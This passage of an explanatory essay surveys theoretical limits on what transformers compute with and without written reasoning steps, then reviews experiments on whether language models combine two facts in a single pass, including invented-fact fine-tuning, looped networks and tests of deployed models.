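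Barrington's translation explains why there are five objects. Suppose one list of permutations composes to σ if a statement a is true, and changes nothing if a is false. A second list does the same with τ and a statement b. A combined list consists of the first list, the second list, the first list undone and the second list undone. If either statement is false, everything cancels. If both are true, the result is σ, then τ, then σ undone, then τ undone, which changes something as long as the order of σ and τ matters. The combined list therefore computes "a and b". Similar constructions handle "not" and "or".

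Each further level of the circuit makes the list about four times as long, so a depth proportional to log n gives a list of polynomial length. With five objects, one can choose σ and τ so that the combined result is a permutation of the same kind, and the device then works at every level. With four or fewer, the combined result leaves every object in place after a few levels. Allender, Pochuev and colleagues (2026) note in *Topology inside NC¹* that algebraic systems in which this happens yield only problems in ACC0, a class inside TC0. A fixed-depth circuit can therefore compose permutations of four objects.

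The answers that a constant-precision network can give in one pass fall within AC0. Theorists have proved that composing permutations of five objects is outside AC0, so this limit doesn't depend on the assumption that TC0 and NC1 differ. However, deciding whether a string has an even number of 1s is also outside AC0, and hardly anyone would call that difficult reasoning.

### The assumption in late 2026

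AI systems settled several long-standing questions in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026, but nobody seems to have settled this one.

The September 2026 paper by Allender and colleagues gives indirect evidence that it was still unknown whether TC0 equals NC1. They describe as open the question of whether certain fixed-depth circuits, with added gates for counting by a composite number such as 6, can solve every problem in EXP, the class of problems that a program can solve in exponential time. TC0 contains everything those circuits can do, and composing permutations takes far less than exponential time, so a proof that permutation composition lies outside TC0 would have settled that question. Nor did these researchers know of a proof that TC0 equals NC1, since it would have solved their main open problem, which is to characterise TC0 by circuits of constant width. Barrington's theorem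 already does this for NC1.

Later results don't appear to have changed this. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of that company's results as of 7 October, lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science, including a proof that random choices add nothing to the power of programs with logarithmic memory, but none on TC0 and NC1. In November, Anthropic published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the claim that P and NP differ. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called the proof the most important complexity result of the year so far, but added that it supplies no technique for separating the traditional classes. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post of 3 December, he wrote that P versus NP was still open.

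A proof that TC0 is smaller than NC1 would make the result about permutations unconditional for networks with logarithmic precision. If the classes turned out to be equal, permutations would no longer be an example, though harder problems in P might still be.

### What more written steps add

How much a chain adds depends on its length. Merrill and Sabharwal write CoT(t(n)) for the problems that some transformer can solve on inputs of length n with t(n) written steps, and prove that

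TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n).

The left side means a transformer can solve any problem that a Turing machine can solve in t(n) steps. (A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a tape.) The right side means a machine with about t(n) + log n memory can do whatever the transformer does. They also show that such a machine needs at most about n² + t(n)² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors.

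| Written steps | What a transformer can do | Known limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | Some problems in TC0 | TC0 |
| About log n | No concrete gain that Merrill and Sabharwal could identify | L |
| About n | Simulate any machine with a fixed number of states, and any Turing machine that stops within n steps | Memory proportional to n, and about n² time |
| Polynomial in n | Everything in P | P |

A model that writes about n² steps for an input of length n can determine whether a route through one-way streets leads from one point to another. Without those steps, it can't do so for inputs of every length unless the complexity class TC0 is larger than theorists expect.

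When the transformer simulates a Turing machine, each token records only the machine's new state, the symbol it just wrote and the direction it moved. The transformer never writes out the whole tape, so a later pass has to work out which symbol is at the current position. It adds up all the recorded moves to find that position, then looks up the most recent token that records a write there.

The constructions depend on three idealisations. First, attention is saturated, meaning each head divides its attention equally among the best-matching positions and ignores the rest. Second, a pass can attend to earlier positions but not to its own, although the theorem on fixed-state machines does not need this restriction. Third, each layer may normalise a chosen part of its input vector, whereas a standard transformer normalises all of it. The limits in the last column require only the logarithmic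 precision.

The memory limit holds because a transformer's cache can be rebuilt from the text. Merrill and Sabharwal imagine a machine that computes one token, writes it down, erases the rest of its memory and starts again from the longer text. It has to store only the written tokens (the t(n) term in t(n) + log n) and the working memory for computing the next token (the log n term).

Li and colleagues tighten the result for short chains. Suppose the prompt has 1,024 tokens and the model writes log₂ 1,024 = 10 steps, each a 0 or a 1. There are only 1,024 possible chains, few enough for a circuit of polynomial size to check in parallel. For each chain, the circuit tests whether the model would have written each token after the ones before it. Exactly one chain passes, and the circuit outputs the answer from that chain. The check adds only a constant to the depth, so with about log n steps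 for a prompt of n tokens, the model stays within TC0, or within AC0 if its precision is constant.

They also prove that a transformer of polynomial width and logarithmic precision can solve every problem in TC0 without any written steps. Some wider transformer of fixed depth can therefore do in one pass whatever a fixed-depth transformer can do with a chain of logarithmic length. This is evidence against assuming that every written step expands what a transformer can compute. The same conversion doesn't work for long chains, because the number of possible chains grows exponentially with their length.

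Their main theorem about those longer chains is that, for any polynomial T(n), a transformer with T(n) written steps can solve every problem that circuits with T(n) gates can solve. The transformer needs only constant precision and vectors whose length grows with log n. Each written token is the output of one gate. In the paper's example, a circuit takes two bits, x₁ and x₂, computes "not x₁", and then combines the result with x₂ in an AND gate. If x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1, the model writes 1 for each gate. To compute the second token, attention fetches x₂ and the first written token, and a perceptron applies AND.

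Since every written token re-enters at the first layer, the circuit can be far deeper than the network.

However, the network also needs information about which gate comes next and where that gate's inputs are. Li and colleagues put this information in the position encodings, the vectors that indicate each token's place in the text. The chain contains only 0s and 1s, and the plan of the calculation is stored in the network. They also allow a different network for every input length, whereas Merrill and Sabharwal use the same construction for all lengths. With polynomially many steps, Li and colleagues therefore get the class P/poly, which is larger than P.

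With wider vectors and logarithmic precision, transformers that write T(n) steps can solve exactly the same problems as circuits of about T(n) + 1 gates, where a single gate may itself solve any problem in TC0. The chain can be viewed as a circuit to which each pass adds one of these gates.

### Adding layers instead of steps

A model could also compose permutations in a single pass, without first writing out the running product. In the first layer, each position could combine its own permutation with its left neighbour's. In the second, it could combine that result with the one from two places back, which gives a product of four, and the third layer would give a product of eight. After ten layers, the last position would hold the product of about a thousand permutations.

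This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the number of layers still has to grow with the length of the list, though only logarithmically. *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (Yehudai, Amsel and Bruna, 2025) reports earlier work showing that transformers of logarithmic depth can simulate any machine with a fixed number of states. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) extended that work under weaker assumptions.

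This makes the limit much less important in practice. Even if each round of doubling took four layers, the 80 layers of Llama 3 70B would allow 20 rounds, enough for a sequence of about a million permutations, which is longer than most prompts. Under the theorem, a network of fixed depth must fail at some length, but that length may be greater than any people will use.

A looped transformer that runs its layers a fixed number of times stays within TC0. If the number of rounds can grow with the length of the text, it can use the doubling method. Adding a polynomial number of positions filled with dots lets the network do more computation in parallel, but the circuit keeps the same fixed depth.

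The permutation problem is among the easier problems that probably lie outside TC0. Li and colleagues call it inherently serial, which seems too strong for a problem that logarithmic depth can handle. The description better suits the circuit value problem, which is to compute the output of a given circuit. This problem is as hard as any in P, so if it had a solution whose depth grew only as some power of log n, every other problem in P would too, which few theorists believe.

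### Four tasks that Li and colleagues trained on

The constructions show that suitable weights exist, but Merrill and Sabharwal note that this doesn't mean training will find them. The limits, however, apply to all weights, including any that training could produce.

Li and colleagues tested what small transformers learn on four tasks:

- adding numbers modulo 7, so that only the remainder after division by 7 counts
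- composing permutations of five objects
- iterated squaring, in which the model starts from a number r and squares it again and again, keeping only the remainder after division by a prime p
- the circuit value problem, with randomly generated circuits

The first task is in TC0 and the other three probably are not. For iterated squaring, this rests on an assumption from cryptography, and the task as they built it doesn't quite meet that assumption's technical conditions. They trained a new network for each task and input length, with fresh random examples at every training step so that the network couldn't memorise them.

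Each task came in three versions. In the base version, the network learned to give the answer immediately. In the chain version, it learned to write out the intermediate results first, such as the running products. A network trained on chains sees many more correct labels per example and might do better for that reason alone. The third version, called "hint", controlled for this by teaching the network to predict the same intermediate results at the positions of the prompt. The network got the extra labels, but its results never went back into the text.

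On the three harder tasks, the chain version beat both others, by a very large margin when the networks had few layers. For permutations, the networks that wrote no steps mostly scored about 20 per cent, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5. A single layer is in principle enough for iterated squaring if the network may write its steps, but the task was hard to learn without a chain. By contrast, and as the theory predicts, shallow networks with hints learned modular addition well at moderate lengths. The chain still helped a good deal on long inputs.

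To save compute, the researchers tested the chain version by feeding the network the correct chain instead of having it write its own. They measured how often it predicted every token correctly, which slightly understates how often it would reach the right answer.

The hint version makes this good evidence that the benefit comes from returning the result to the text, and not just from the additional teaching. But it isn't evidence that the failing networks had reached the theoretical limit, because on a short list a few layers would be enough for the doubling method, if the network learned it. We can't tell from the theorems whether a given network failed because it had too few layers or because it didn't learn the method. The researchers, who knew a step-by-step method for each task, also wrote the chains, so whether a network would come up with a useful chain by itself is a separate question.

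### Composing two functions, or any fixed number

A two-hop question, such as "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?", has two steps however long the prompt is. The TC0 results concern problems whose number of dependent steps grows with the input, so they give no reason to think a transformer cannot answer a two-hop question.

Other limits do concern a fixed number of steps. In 2024, Binghui Peng and colleagues published one for a single transformer layer that needs no unproved assumption. Suppose a prompt contains a table of songs and their performers, a table of performers and their spouses, and finally the name of a song, and the model must name the spouse of that song's performer. In a one-layer network, what each entry of the second table contributes to the last position depends only on that entry and the song, because no earlier layer has brought in information about the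 performer. The second table's total contribution is therefore the same whoever the performer is. Since the answer must be right for every possible performer, this contribution must encode the whole second table.

A table that lists a spouse for each of n performers, with n possible spouses, takes n log₂ n bits. For 10,000 performers, that is about 133,000 bits. If the layer's attention heads together return 8,192 numbers of 16 bits each, they can carry only about 131,000 bits, so the network must sometimes fail.

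A second layer removes the difficulty, because the first layer can fetch the performer and the second can use the performer to look up the spouse. A written step also removes it, because the one-layer network can write the performer's name and then look that name up in the second table on the next pass. This toy case is therefore an example of what the first premise requires, a two-hop inference that the network provably can't complete in one parallel reading but can complete in two passes. However, the result depends on the network having a single layer. More generally, Yehudai and colleagues report that Chen, Peng and Wu proved in 2024 that transformers with L layers are strictly weaker at composing functions than transformers with L + 1 layers.

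Yehudai and colleagues study tree-structured questions, where the answer to each part depends on the answers to smaller parts. One of their examples is "Among all U.S. states, which one's highest mountain has the lowest elevation?" Answering it takes many look-ups, but those for different states don't depend on one another. Yehudai and colleagues prove that a transformer with L − 1 layers can answer every question whose tree has depth L. It solves all the parts on one level at the same time, then moves up a level. The number of layers needed therefore depends on how deeply the parts are nested, not on how many facts the question involves.

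The paper compares the deep transformer with two alternatives. A shallow transformer can answer a tree question with n parts if it writes about n tokens, but about log n tokens are not enough, assuming that TC0 and NC1 differ. It needs fewer parameters than the deep transformer but can't do its steps in parallel. A recurrent network, which reads the input one item at a time and carries a memory forward, needs only memory proportional to log n if the parts arrive in a convenient order. In a bad order, it may need memory proportional to n. To answer all such questions, the deep transformer needs more depth as n grows, the shallow one needs more written tokens, and the recurrent network needs more memory, so writing a chain of tokens is one of several ways to handle larger questions.

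The question about *Imagine* is a tree with a single branch and very little depth. The bit-counting limit doesn't apply to it either, because the facts about Lennon and Ono are stored in the network's weights and attention doesn't have to carry them from a table in the prompt. None of these theorems rules out a model with dozens of layers answering the question in one pass. If such a model fails, the cause must be what it learned and the layers where training stored the two facts.

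## Training experiments with invented facts

Companies rarely disclose the text they train their models on, which makes it hard to find out why a deployed model can or can't answer a two-hop question immediately. Some researchers therefore make up facts, train a model on them, and ask it questions that combine them.

### Why the facts are invented

Suppose someone asks a model for the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*, and it immediately answers "Yoko Ono". It may have retrieved Lennon and then his spouse, or it may have learned to link the song directly to Ono, since many articles mention both. We can't tell which from the answer alone.

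Researchers can use invented facts to rule out the possibility that a model memorised the answer. Suppose one training text says that Russ's spouse is Hay, another says that Hay was born in Showing, and no text mentions Russ and Showing together. If the model beats chance on many questions like "Where was Russ's spouse born?", it must be combining the facts. The researchers can also ask about each fact separately to check that the model has learned it.

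A failure is harder to interpret. John Lennon appears in a great many contexts in a model's training data, but Hay appears in only a few artificial sentences, so the model may be less able to use what it learned about Hay.

### Knowing both facts without combining them

Balesni and colleagues made up 693 triplets, each naming a person, that person's spouse and the spouse's city of birth. In one triplet, these are Russ, Hay and Showing. The two-hop question asks where Russ's spouse was born, and Hay is the bridge entity. Every name was a single token in Llama 3's vocabulary.

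They fine-tuned, or further trained, four finished models on these facts: Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o.

| | 450 demonstration triplets | 243 test triplets |
|---|---|---|
| Each fact separately | Training | Training |
| Two-hop question, answer after a written step | Training | Test |
| Two-hop question, immediate answer | Training | Test |

The demonstration triplets taught the models what a two-hop question looks like and how to answer it both ways. With 30 wordings of every question, there were 450 × 4 × 30 + 243 × 2 × 30 = 68,580 training examples. In the immediate condition, the researchers allowed the two open models to output only possible answers, so that neither could write an intermediate step.

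All four models learned the separate facts, Llama perfectly, and answered most of the new two-hop questions correctly when they wrote out the spouse's name first. GPT-4o did worse at this than GPT-4o-mini, possibly because of how OpenAI's fine-tuning service works. When they had to answer immediately, all four models performed at chance.

A model can get every answer wrong and still be close, for example by ranking the right city second each time. To check for this, the researchers measured the loss, which is higher when a model gives the correct answer less probability. For Llama and Qwen, the loss was almost the same for the correct cities as for cities shuffled at random among the questions. These models did not favor Showing when asked about Russ's spouse.

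This result clearly separates knowing two facts from composing them in a single pass. Once "Hay" is in the text, the model's weights lead to Showing, but the same weights don't favour Showing at all before then. For these models and questions, this supports the first premise of the argument about sequences, that no single pass draws the inference. It leaves open whether a pass in the written chain holds the conclusion, since a single pass does give Showing a high probability after "Hay was born in".

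### Two repairs that failed

One possible explanation was that the model stored the second fact in an earlier layer than the first. Balesni and colleagues point out that this can't be the full explanation. If training spread facts evenly over the layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order by chance, and accuracy should be around 50 per cent.

They also tested the explanation directly by training Llama in stages. Only layers 0 to 12 could change while it learned who was married to whom, and only layers 12 to 24 while it learned the birthplaces. It then practised two-hop questions with all layers free to change, and they ran the whole cycle twice. The loss on immediate answers fell slightly but stayed close to chance. Training in stages also made the model worse at recalling single facts and at answering with written steps, so the test was imperfect, but it suggests that storing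 the facts in the right order across the layers is not enough.

The other repair added a training objective that rewarded the network for finding the bridge. At the last token of the phrase that describes the spouse, the objective pushed the state after layer 10 either to predict the token "Hay" or to resemble the input vector for "Hay". The model learned to do this for the demonstration triplets but not for the test triplets, so it had probably memorised each bridge separately. The objective also didn't reward using the bridge to look up a city, which Balesni and colleagues list as a limitation.

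They suspect a mismatch between two roles of the bridge. The first fact trains the network to produce "Hay" as an output, and the second to respond to "Hay" as an input. Nothing in this training makes the internal state that leads to the output "Hay" usable as an input. Writing the name solves the problem by turning the output into an input.

### When immediate answers succeed

Llama's immediate accuracy rose above zero when both facts about a triplet always appeared in the same training document. This is weak evidence of composition because, as Balesni and colleagues acknowledge, a model that reads about Russ and Showing in one document can learn to associate them directly. Adding unrelated facts to the documents could lower accuracy, though the loss stayed better than chance. A model that had learned only which names and cities occur together would also beat chance, by guessing among the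 cities in the right document.

Llama also got some answers right without fine-tuning when the prompt contained the facts, mixed in random order with those of ten other triplets. Attention can then fetch both facts from the prompt, so the network doesn't have to retrieve either from its weights.

Experiments in which only one of the facts is invented are more telling. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, fine-tuned models on statements such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo". The models could then say that people in John Doe's city speak Japanese. Balesni and colleagues later ran a similar test, in which an invented fact led to a real bridge entity and the models already knew the second fact. When the models answered immediately, their accuracy averaged about 20 per cent. This is far from reliable, but no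 document could have linked the invented person to the answer, so the models must sometimes have combined the two facts without writing out any intermediate steps.

The result changed the researchers' conclusion. *The Two-Hop Curse*, the 2024 version of their paper, suggested that the inability to reason without written steps might be a fundamental limitation of language models. Its title referred to the "reversal curse", the finding that a model trained on "A is B" doesn't automatically learn "B is A". The later version, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, warns that experiments with invented facts can make models look less capable than they are, while experiments with real facts can make them look more capable. The later view seems right, because one kind of success is enough to refute a universal limit, even though all four models failed completely when both facts were invented.

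### Learning each fact twice

Earlier work with small networks suggests why knowing both facts might not be enough for a model. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 random facts linking 2,000 entities, with 20 facts about each entity. They also trained it on two-hop questions built from 95 per cent of these facts, about seven questions for every fact. The other 5 per cent appeared in training only as separate facts.

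After 14,000 training steps, the network had learned over 99 per cent of its training examples but answered at most 9 per cent of new two-hop questions. After about 50 times as many steps, it answered nearly all new questions built from the 95 per cent. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. Accuracy on questions built from the reserved 5 per cent was still zero after two million steps.

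Wang and colleagues explain both results by how much the network has to store. At first it memorises the answer to each two-hop question, but it could instead store one copy of the facts in the lower layers for the first step and another in the upper layers for the second. Keeping two copies at most doubles the number of facts to store, while memorising adds about seven answers per fact, and long training slowly favours the solution that stores less. With 18 questions per fact, the network learned to combine facts before it had finished fitting its training examples. But nothing in training pushes the network to store a fact in the upper layers unless some question uses it as a second step, so it never stored the reserved facts there.

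(Grokking itself may matter less than this history suggests. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports that networks can acquire a general method of composing facts without it, and can go through it without acquiring one.)

The same network did learn to compare two entities, even when it had seen the relevant facts only separately. Comparing two people's ages also takes two facts, but neither look-up depends on the other, so the network needs only one copy of each fact. As in the theorems on tree-structured questions, the number of dependent steps matters here rather than the number of facts.

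Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, looked for the second copy by measuring how much their networks could store. Suppose there are N people, each with R relations to others, such as a boss or a best friend. Naming one of N people takes log₂ N bits, so storing every fact once takes N × R × log₂ N bits, and storing every two-hop answer takes N × R² × log₂ N. For 10,000 people with 17 relations each, this gives:

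| How the network answers two-hop questions | Bits it has to store |
|---|---|
| Stores each fact once and uses the same copy for both steps | 2.3 million |
| Stores each fact twice, once for each step | 4.5 million |
| Memorises every two-hop answer | 38 million |

Earlier research had found that transformers store at most about two bits per parameter (a number adjusted during training), so a network's size limits which of these methods it can use. Johnston and colleagues trained networks with 250,000 to 15 million parameters on up to 250,000 invented people. When the networks answered immediately, what they had learned fitted the second row. When they wrote out the intermediate person, it came close to the first row. These estimates are rough, since the networks stored only about 1.6 bits per parameter on single facts, but they favour the two-copy account over the alternatives.

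The networks' mistakes fitted it too. The researchers withheld particular people, relations or facts from one position in the two-hop training questions, while still teaching every fact separately. Networks that answered immediately always failed when a withheld element appeared in that position. Networks that wrote out the steps always succeeded when the second fact was new to that position, but always failed when the person at the start of the question was. Networks therefore also have to learn to write the steps, and small networks can fail at this.

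*How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) reports a narrower test that removed certain facts from only the second step of the training questions. The network then failed on questions that needed those facts as the second step, even though it had seen them in other roles.

### People who never appear in a combination

If a model has to see facts in combination, better training text might solve the problem. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) tested this with 100,000 invented people. Each had six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer, as well as a friend and an enemy. The researchers trained GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) from scratch on short biographies of all 100,000 people.

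For one group of people, the exposed group, the training text also contained combined facts, such as the birthday of someone's friend. People in the held-out group appeared only in separate biographies. Friends and enemies always came from the same group, so no held-out person served as a bridge. The researchers tried nine kinds of additional text, which differed in whether they named the bridge and whether they used ordinary sentences or database-style entries. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about three quarters of the exposed people and tested it on the others.

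| Combinations in the training text | Two-hop accuracy, exposed people | Two-hop accuracy, held-out people | Single facts, held-out people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% | 97% |
| Sentences that name the bridge | 2% | 2% | 89% |
| Sentences that leave it out | 54% | 1% | 75% |
| Database entries that leave it out | 71% | 1% | 40% |
| All four kinds of combination | 76% | 1% | 82% |

No kind of text helped with the held-out people. Some of the additional text made the model forget single facts about them, which could explain part of the failure, but not most of it. If the model knew 82 per cent of the facts and could combine any two it knew, it should have answered about two thirds of the questions (0.82 × 0.82 = 0.67), but it answered only 1 per cent. A network of the same size with a more modern, Llama-like design showed the same pattern.

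The success with exposed people is harder to interpret because the model may have recalled some of the answers instead of working them out. The questions were new to it at the fine-tuning stage, but its earlier training text had contained combinations about these same people. Karmim and colleagues also suspect that it learned associations for particular people rather than a reusable method. Three-hop accuracy never rose above 2 per cent, even for exposed people.

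Sentences naming the bridge did not help by themselves. A model can be trained on many worked-out combinations and still not learn to leave out the middle step.

Karmim and colleagues conclude that models can compose facts at once only if they have been exposed to combinations. Their evidence is strong for standard transformers trained in the usual way. But their largest network had only 774 million parameters, and all of their networks ran each layer once per token.

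### Running the same layers twice

If the problem is that the upper layers lack a copy of the second fact, a model that uses the same layers for both steps shouldn't need one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tried such a model in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (August 2026). They started from the random network of facts that Wang and colleagues had used, and kept the same 5 per cent of facts out of the two-hop training questions. But their test distinguished questions whose first fact had been kept out from those whose second fact had been.

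| First fact | Second fact | Standard transformer | Looped transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training questions | Used in training questions | Learns to answer | 100% |
| Reserved | Used in training questions | Improves late in training | 97% |
| Used in training questions | Reserved | Near chance | 97% |
| Reserved | Reserved | Near chance | 84% |

The standard transformer has serious trouble with a reserved fact only in the second step. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that when the network is trained on a single fact, the lower layers already find the answer and the upper layers only pass it to the output, so this training does not teach the upper layers to look anything up. To check this, they gave the upper layers extra training on the reserved facts, presented as internal states rather than tokens. This training included no two-hop questions, but performance on the two failing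 types improved substantially.

The same pattern may explain why models can combine an invented fact with a real one. In those experiments, the invented fact came first and the real one second. A real fact, such as the language people speak in Tokyo, has probably served as a second step in many training texts. However, Johnston and colleagues found that the first fact also had to be familiar, though their networks were much smaller.

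The looped network has four layers of weights and runs them twice, so what it learns from a separate fact is available in both rounds. On natural-language questions drawn from the Wikidata database, looped networks still answered 74 to 79 per cent correctly when only the second fact was reserved, and 62 to 66 per cent when both were. Both rounds take place before the network outputs a token, so these networks can combine facts they have never seen together without writing anything in between.

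*Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, November 2026) makes this remedy look less dependable. Zhang and Chen built two separate worlds of 500 invented entities each. They taught a network the single facts of both worlds but two-hop sentences from only one, and asked it two-hop questions about the other. An ordinary looped network never got more than 1.2 per cent of these right. They attribute this to the bridge reaching the second round as an internal state rather than as a token's input vector. They limit this explanation to training sets like theirs, with two or four two-hop sentences per fact, because a looped network can succeed when it sees many more. The network in the August experiments saw about seven per fact.

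They then designed Baton, a family of looped networks. After the first round, a Baton network converts its best guess at the bridge into the vector that the corresponding token would have at the input, and the second round reads that vector. The second round thus receives the bridge as a word, though no word has been added to the text. Two of the three versions answered almost every question about the second world. This result supports the idea of a mismatch between the bridge as output and as input. It also suggests that, at least in this small case, a written step matters because of the form in which it returns the bridge to the network, and that the network can get the bridge in that form without generating a sequence of tokens.

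However, Zhang and Chen got these results by training the networks only on the final answer of each sentence, as most controlled studies of two-hop questions do. Real language models learn to predict every token. When the researchers trained the simplest Baton network that way, its accuracy on the second world fell from nearly 100 per cent to zero. In a sentence like "a's mother's birthplace is c", the network now had to predict the next relation, "birthplace", at the position where it should identify the mother. Once the researchers dropped this target, the network learned to answer the questions, though its accuracy later declined.

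A more elaborate version, which computes the bridge in a separate stream with no prediction targets of its own, reached 78 per cent on average under ordinary training and then lost part of that. During the decline it could still recall both facts, but the second step stopped working. The researchers traced part of the problem to quirks of the training set. Removing those raised the average peak to 93 per cent but didn't prevent the decline. So even if a network can compose facts and learns to do so for a while, ordinary training can still weaken the ability.

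### Larger models, with the facts in the prompt

The networks trained from scratch in the studies described so far were all tiny by 2026 standards. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained 64 models from scratch with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, mostly on a trillion tokens of ordinary web text. He then tested them on invented facts in the prompt, so the models had to combine facts rather than recall them from their weights. The prompt gave the birth years of three people, said that each of three others was born in the same year as one of the first three, and asked for the birth year of someone in the second group.

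Random guessing among the three years would be right a third of the time. Nearly all the models scored within five percentage points of that, although they were almost perfect when the prompt stated the year directly. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did better, at about 50 per cent, and most of their advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text surrounded the facts. Rewording the questions or using facts other than birth years didn't raise the scores.

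This extends the dissociation to models that cost roughly $100,000 each to train, and to facts that are visible to the model. But Allen-Zhu tested the models without the further training that deployed models receive, and he expects that larger ones may well learn the skill. He recommends including simple two-hop examples early in training, which fits the evidence that models need examples of facts being combined.

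*ImplicitHop* (2026) reports that larger, recent DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models combined up to three invented facts from the prompt with at least 94 per cent accuracy when their written reasoning was switched off. The 8-billion-parameter result and the failures of the much smaller networks therefore do not apply to every model.

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small models to answer two-, three- and four-hop questions immediately. The models learned to do this, but the training data they needed grew exponentially with the number of hops, and the number of layers they needed grew linearly. Starting with the easier questions reduced the need for data but did not remove it. A model's layers and training data therefore limit how many hops it can complete at once, but for the large models of 2026 that limit can be well above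 two, at least when the facts are in the prompt.

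## Tests on deployed models with facts they already know

In those experiments, the invented facts appeared only in a few artificial sentences, and most of the models were small. A leading company's model was trained on many texts about John Lennon and Yoko Ono, so it might combine facts about them far more easily. Researchers have to test this by asking deployed models about the real world, but then a model may have memorized the right answer instead of combining facts to reach it, which is the problem others avoided by inventing facts.

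### The compositionality gap

Ofir Press and colleagues gave this failure its usual name, the compositionality gap, in 2023. As Zhang and colleagues summarise it, a model shows the gap when it fails two-hop questions although it answers the corresponding single questions correctly. The size of the gap is the share of two-hop questions the model gets wrong, counting only those whose two facts it gets right separately. If a model knows both facts for 100 questions and misses 40 of the combinations, its gap is 40 per cent.

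Press and colleagues found roughly that gap in the GPT-3 family. Larger models knew more facts but were no better at combining the ones they knew.

Later studies gave less uniform results. Zhang and colleagues note that the failures varied with the subject matter and the set-up. One reason is that a question meant to require two hops may have a shortcut. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2025) gives this example: which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year the actress Scarlett Johansson was born? The bridge entity is the year, 1984, and the answer is the United States. But Johansson is American, and her name appears near "United States" in many texts. A model that has learned this association can answer correctly without working out the year. It could also guess the United States because that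 country has hosted the Summer Games more often than any other. In both cases the experimenter would wrongly record that the model had combined two facts.

Yang and colleagues therefore excluded questions whose first entity (here Johansson) and answer might have appeared together in the training text. They couldn't be certain which ones had, because companies rarely publish that text. On the remaining questions, the results depended heavily on the bridge. When it was a country, the best models immediately answered about 80 per cent of the questions whose separate facts they knew, compared with about 5 per cent when it was a year. Testing only countries would have led to the opposite conclusion about the same models from testing only years.

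### Questions that run through a number

In January 2026, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt published results on a new set of questions designed to make guessing and memorising as little help as possible. Most start by asking for a whole number, such as an element's atomic number, the age at which a famous person died, or the number of seats a US state has in the House of Representatives. The next step uses that number to look up another fact, such as the element with that atomic number, the state that joined the Union in that position, or the winner of a Nobel Prize or an Oscar for the year 1900 plus the number. Further steps ask for the state's flower or motto, or for the day of the month on which the prizewinner was born. That day can then be used for another lookup.

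- Two hops: which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death?
- Three hops: what is the flower of the state whose place in the order of joining the Union equals Alexander Pushkin's age at death?
- Four hops: take Che Guevara's age at death, find the best actress at the Academy Awards ceremony with that number, take the day of the month on which she was born, and name the state that joined the Union in that position.

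Probably no training text connects Pushkin with a particular state flower. Greenblatt also chose question types with so many possible answers that a model which always gave the most common one would score below 5 per cent, and the same holds for the intermediate answers. He left out steps where the description is almost a name. For example, writers so often call Andrew Johnson the "17th US president" that identifying him from that phrase hardly counts as a hop.

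He then checked that the questions were answerable. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got 99.7 per cent of the single steps right when he asked about them separately, and 96.8 per cent of the full questions right when it could reason first. So when this model fails to answer without reasoning first, it is very rarely because it lacks a fact.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
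| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 34% |

"Filler" means that the prompt counted from 1 to 300 after the question. The numbers give the network more positions to compute at, but they don't state any step towards the answer. Because they are part of the prompt, the model still reads the whole prompt in a single parallel pass before it begins its answer. Repeating the question several times helped about as much as filler. For GPT-4, the table gives the best score from these set-ups.

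Two-hop accuracy rose about sixfold from GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Pro, though Opus 4.5 did worse than the older Opus 4. On four hops, every model scored at or near chance. Gemini's drop there was steeper than one might expect. Its accuracy fell by a little under half from two hops to three, and the same proportional fall from three to four would have left it at about 19 per cent.

The Gemini scores may be too high because the model may sometimes have reasoned before answering. Google doesn't let users switch off this model's reasoning, so Greenblatt wrote the beginning of its reply himself and sent it through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. He counted a response as wrong if any reasoning came back with it, but OpenRouter may not always have passed the reasoning on. Greenblatt put the chance of a serious overestimate at a bit under 10 per cent. An overestimate is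 less likely because Gemini scored about the same when he raised the limit of 20 tokens per reply, and it failed at four hops, where hidden reasoning should have helped most.

Accuracy also depends on which facts the questions use. When Greenblatt kept only two-hop questions about facts he thought were better known, Opus 4's accuracy with filler rose from 31 to 52 per cent, while Gemini's fell from 60 to 53. He suggests, without much confidence, that Gemini is unusually good at recalling who won which award, and the easier set had no questions about awards.

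The bridge in nearly all these questions is a number, and in many it is a year, the type of bridge models had so much trouble with in Yang and colleagues' tests. The award questions also require the model to add 1900, which Greenblatt doesn't count as a hop. His figures may therefore understate how often the same models could name a performer's spouse.

### Recalling facts side by side and one after another

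Greenblatt ran two further tests that help to separate recalling facts from using one fact to find the next.

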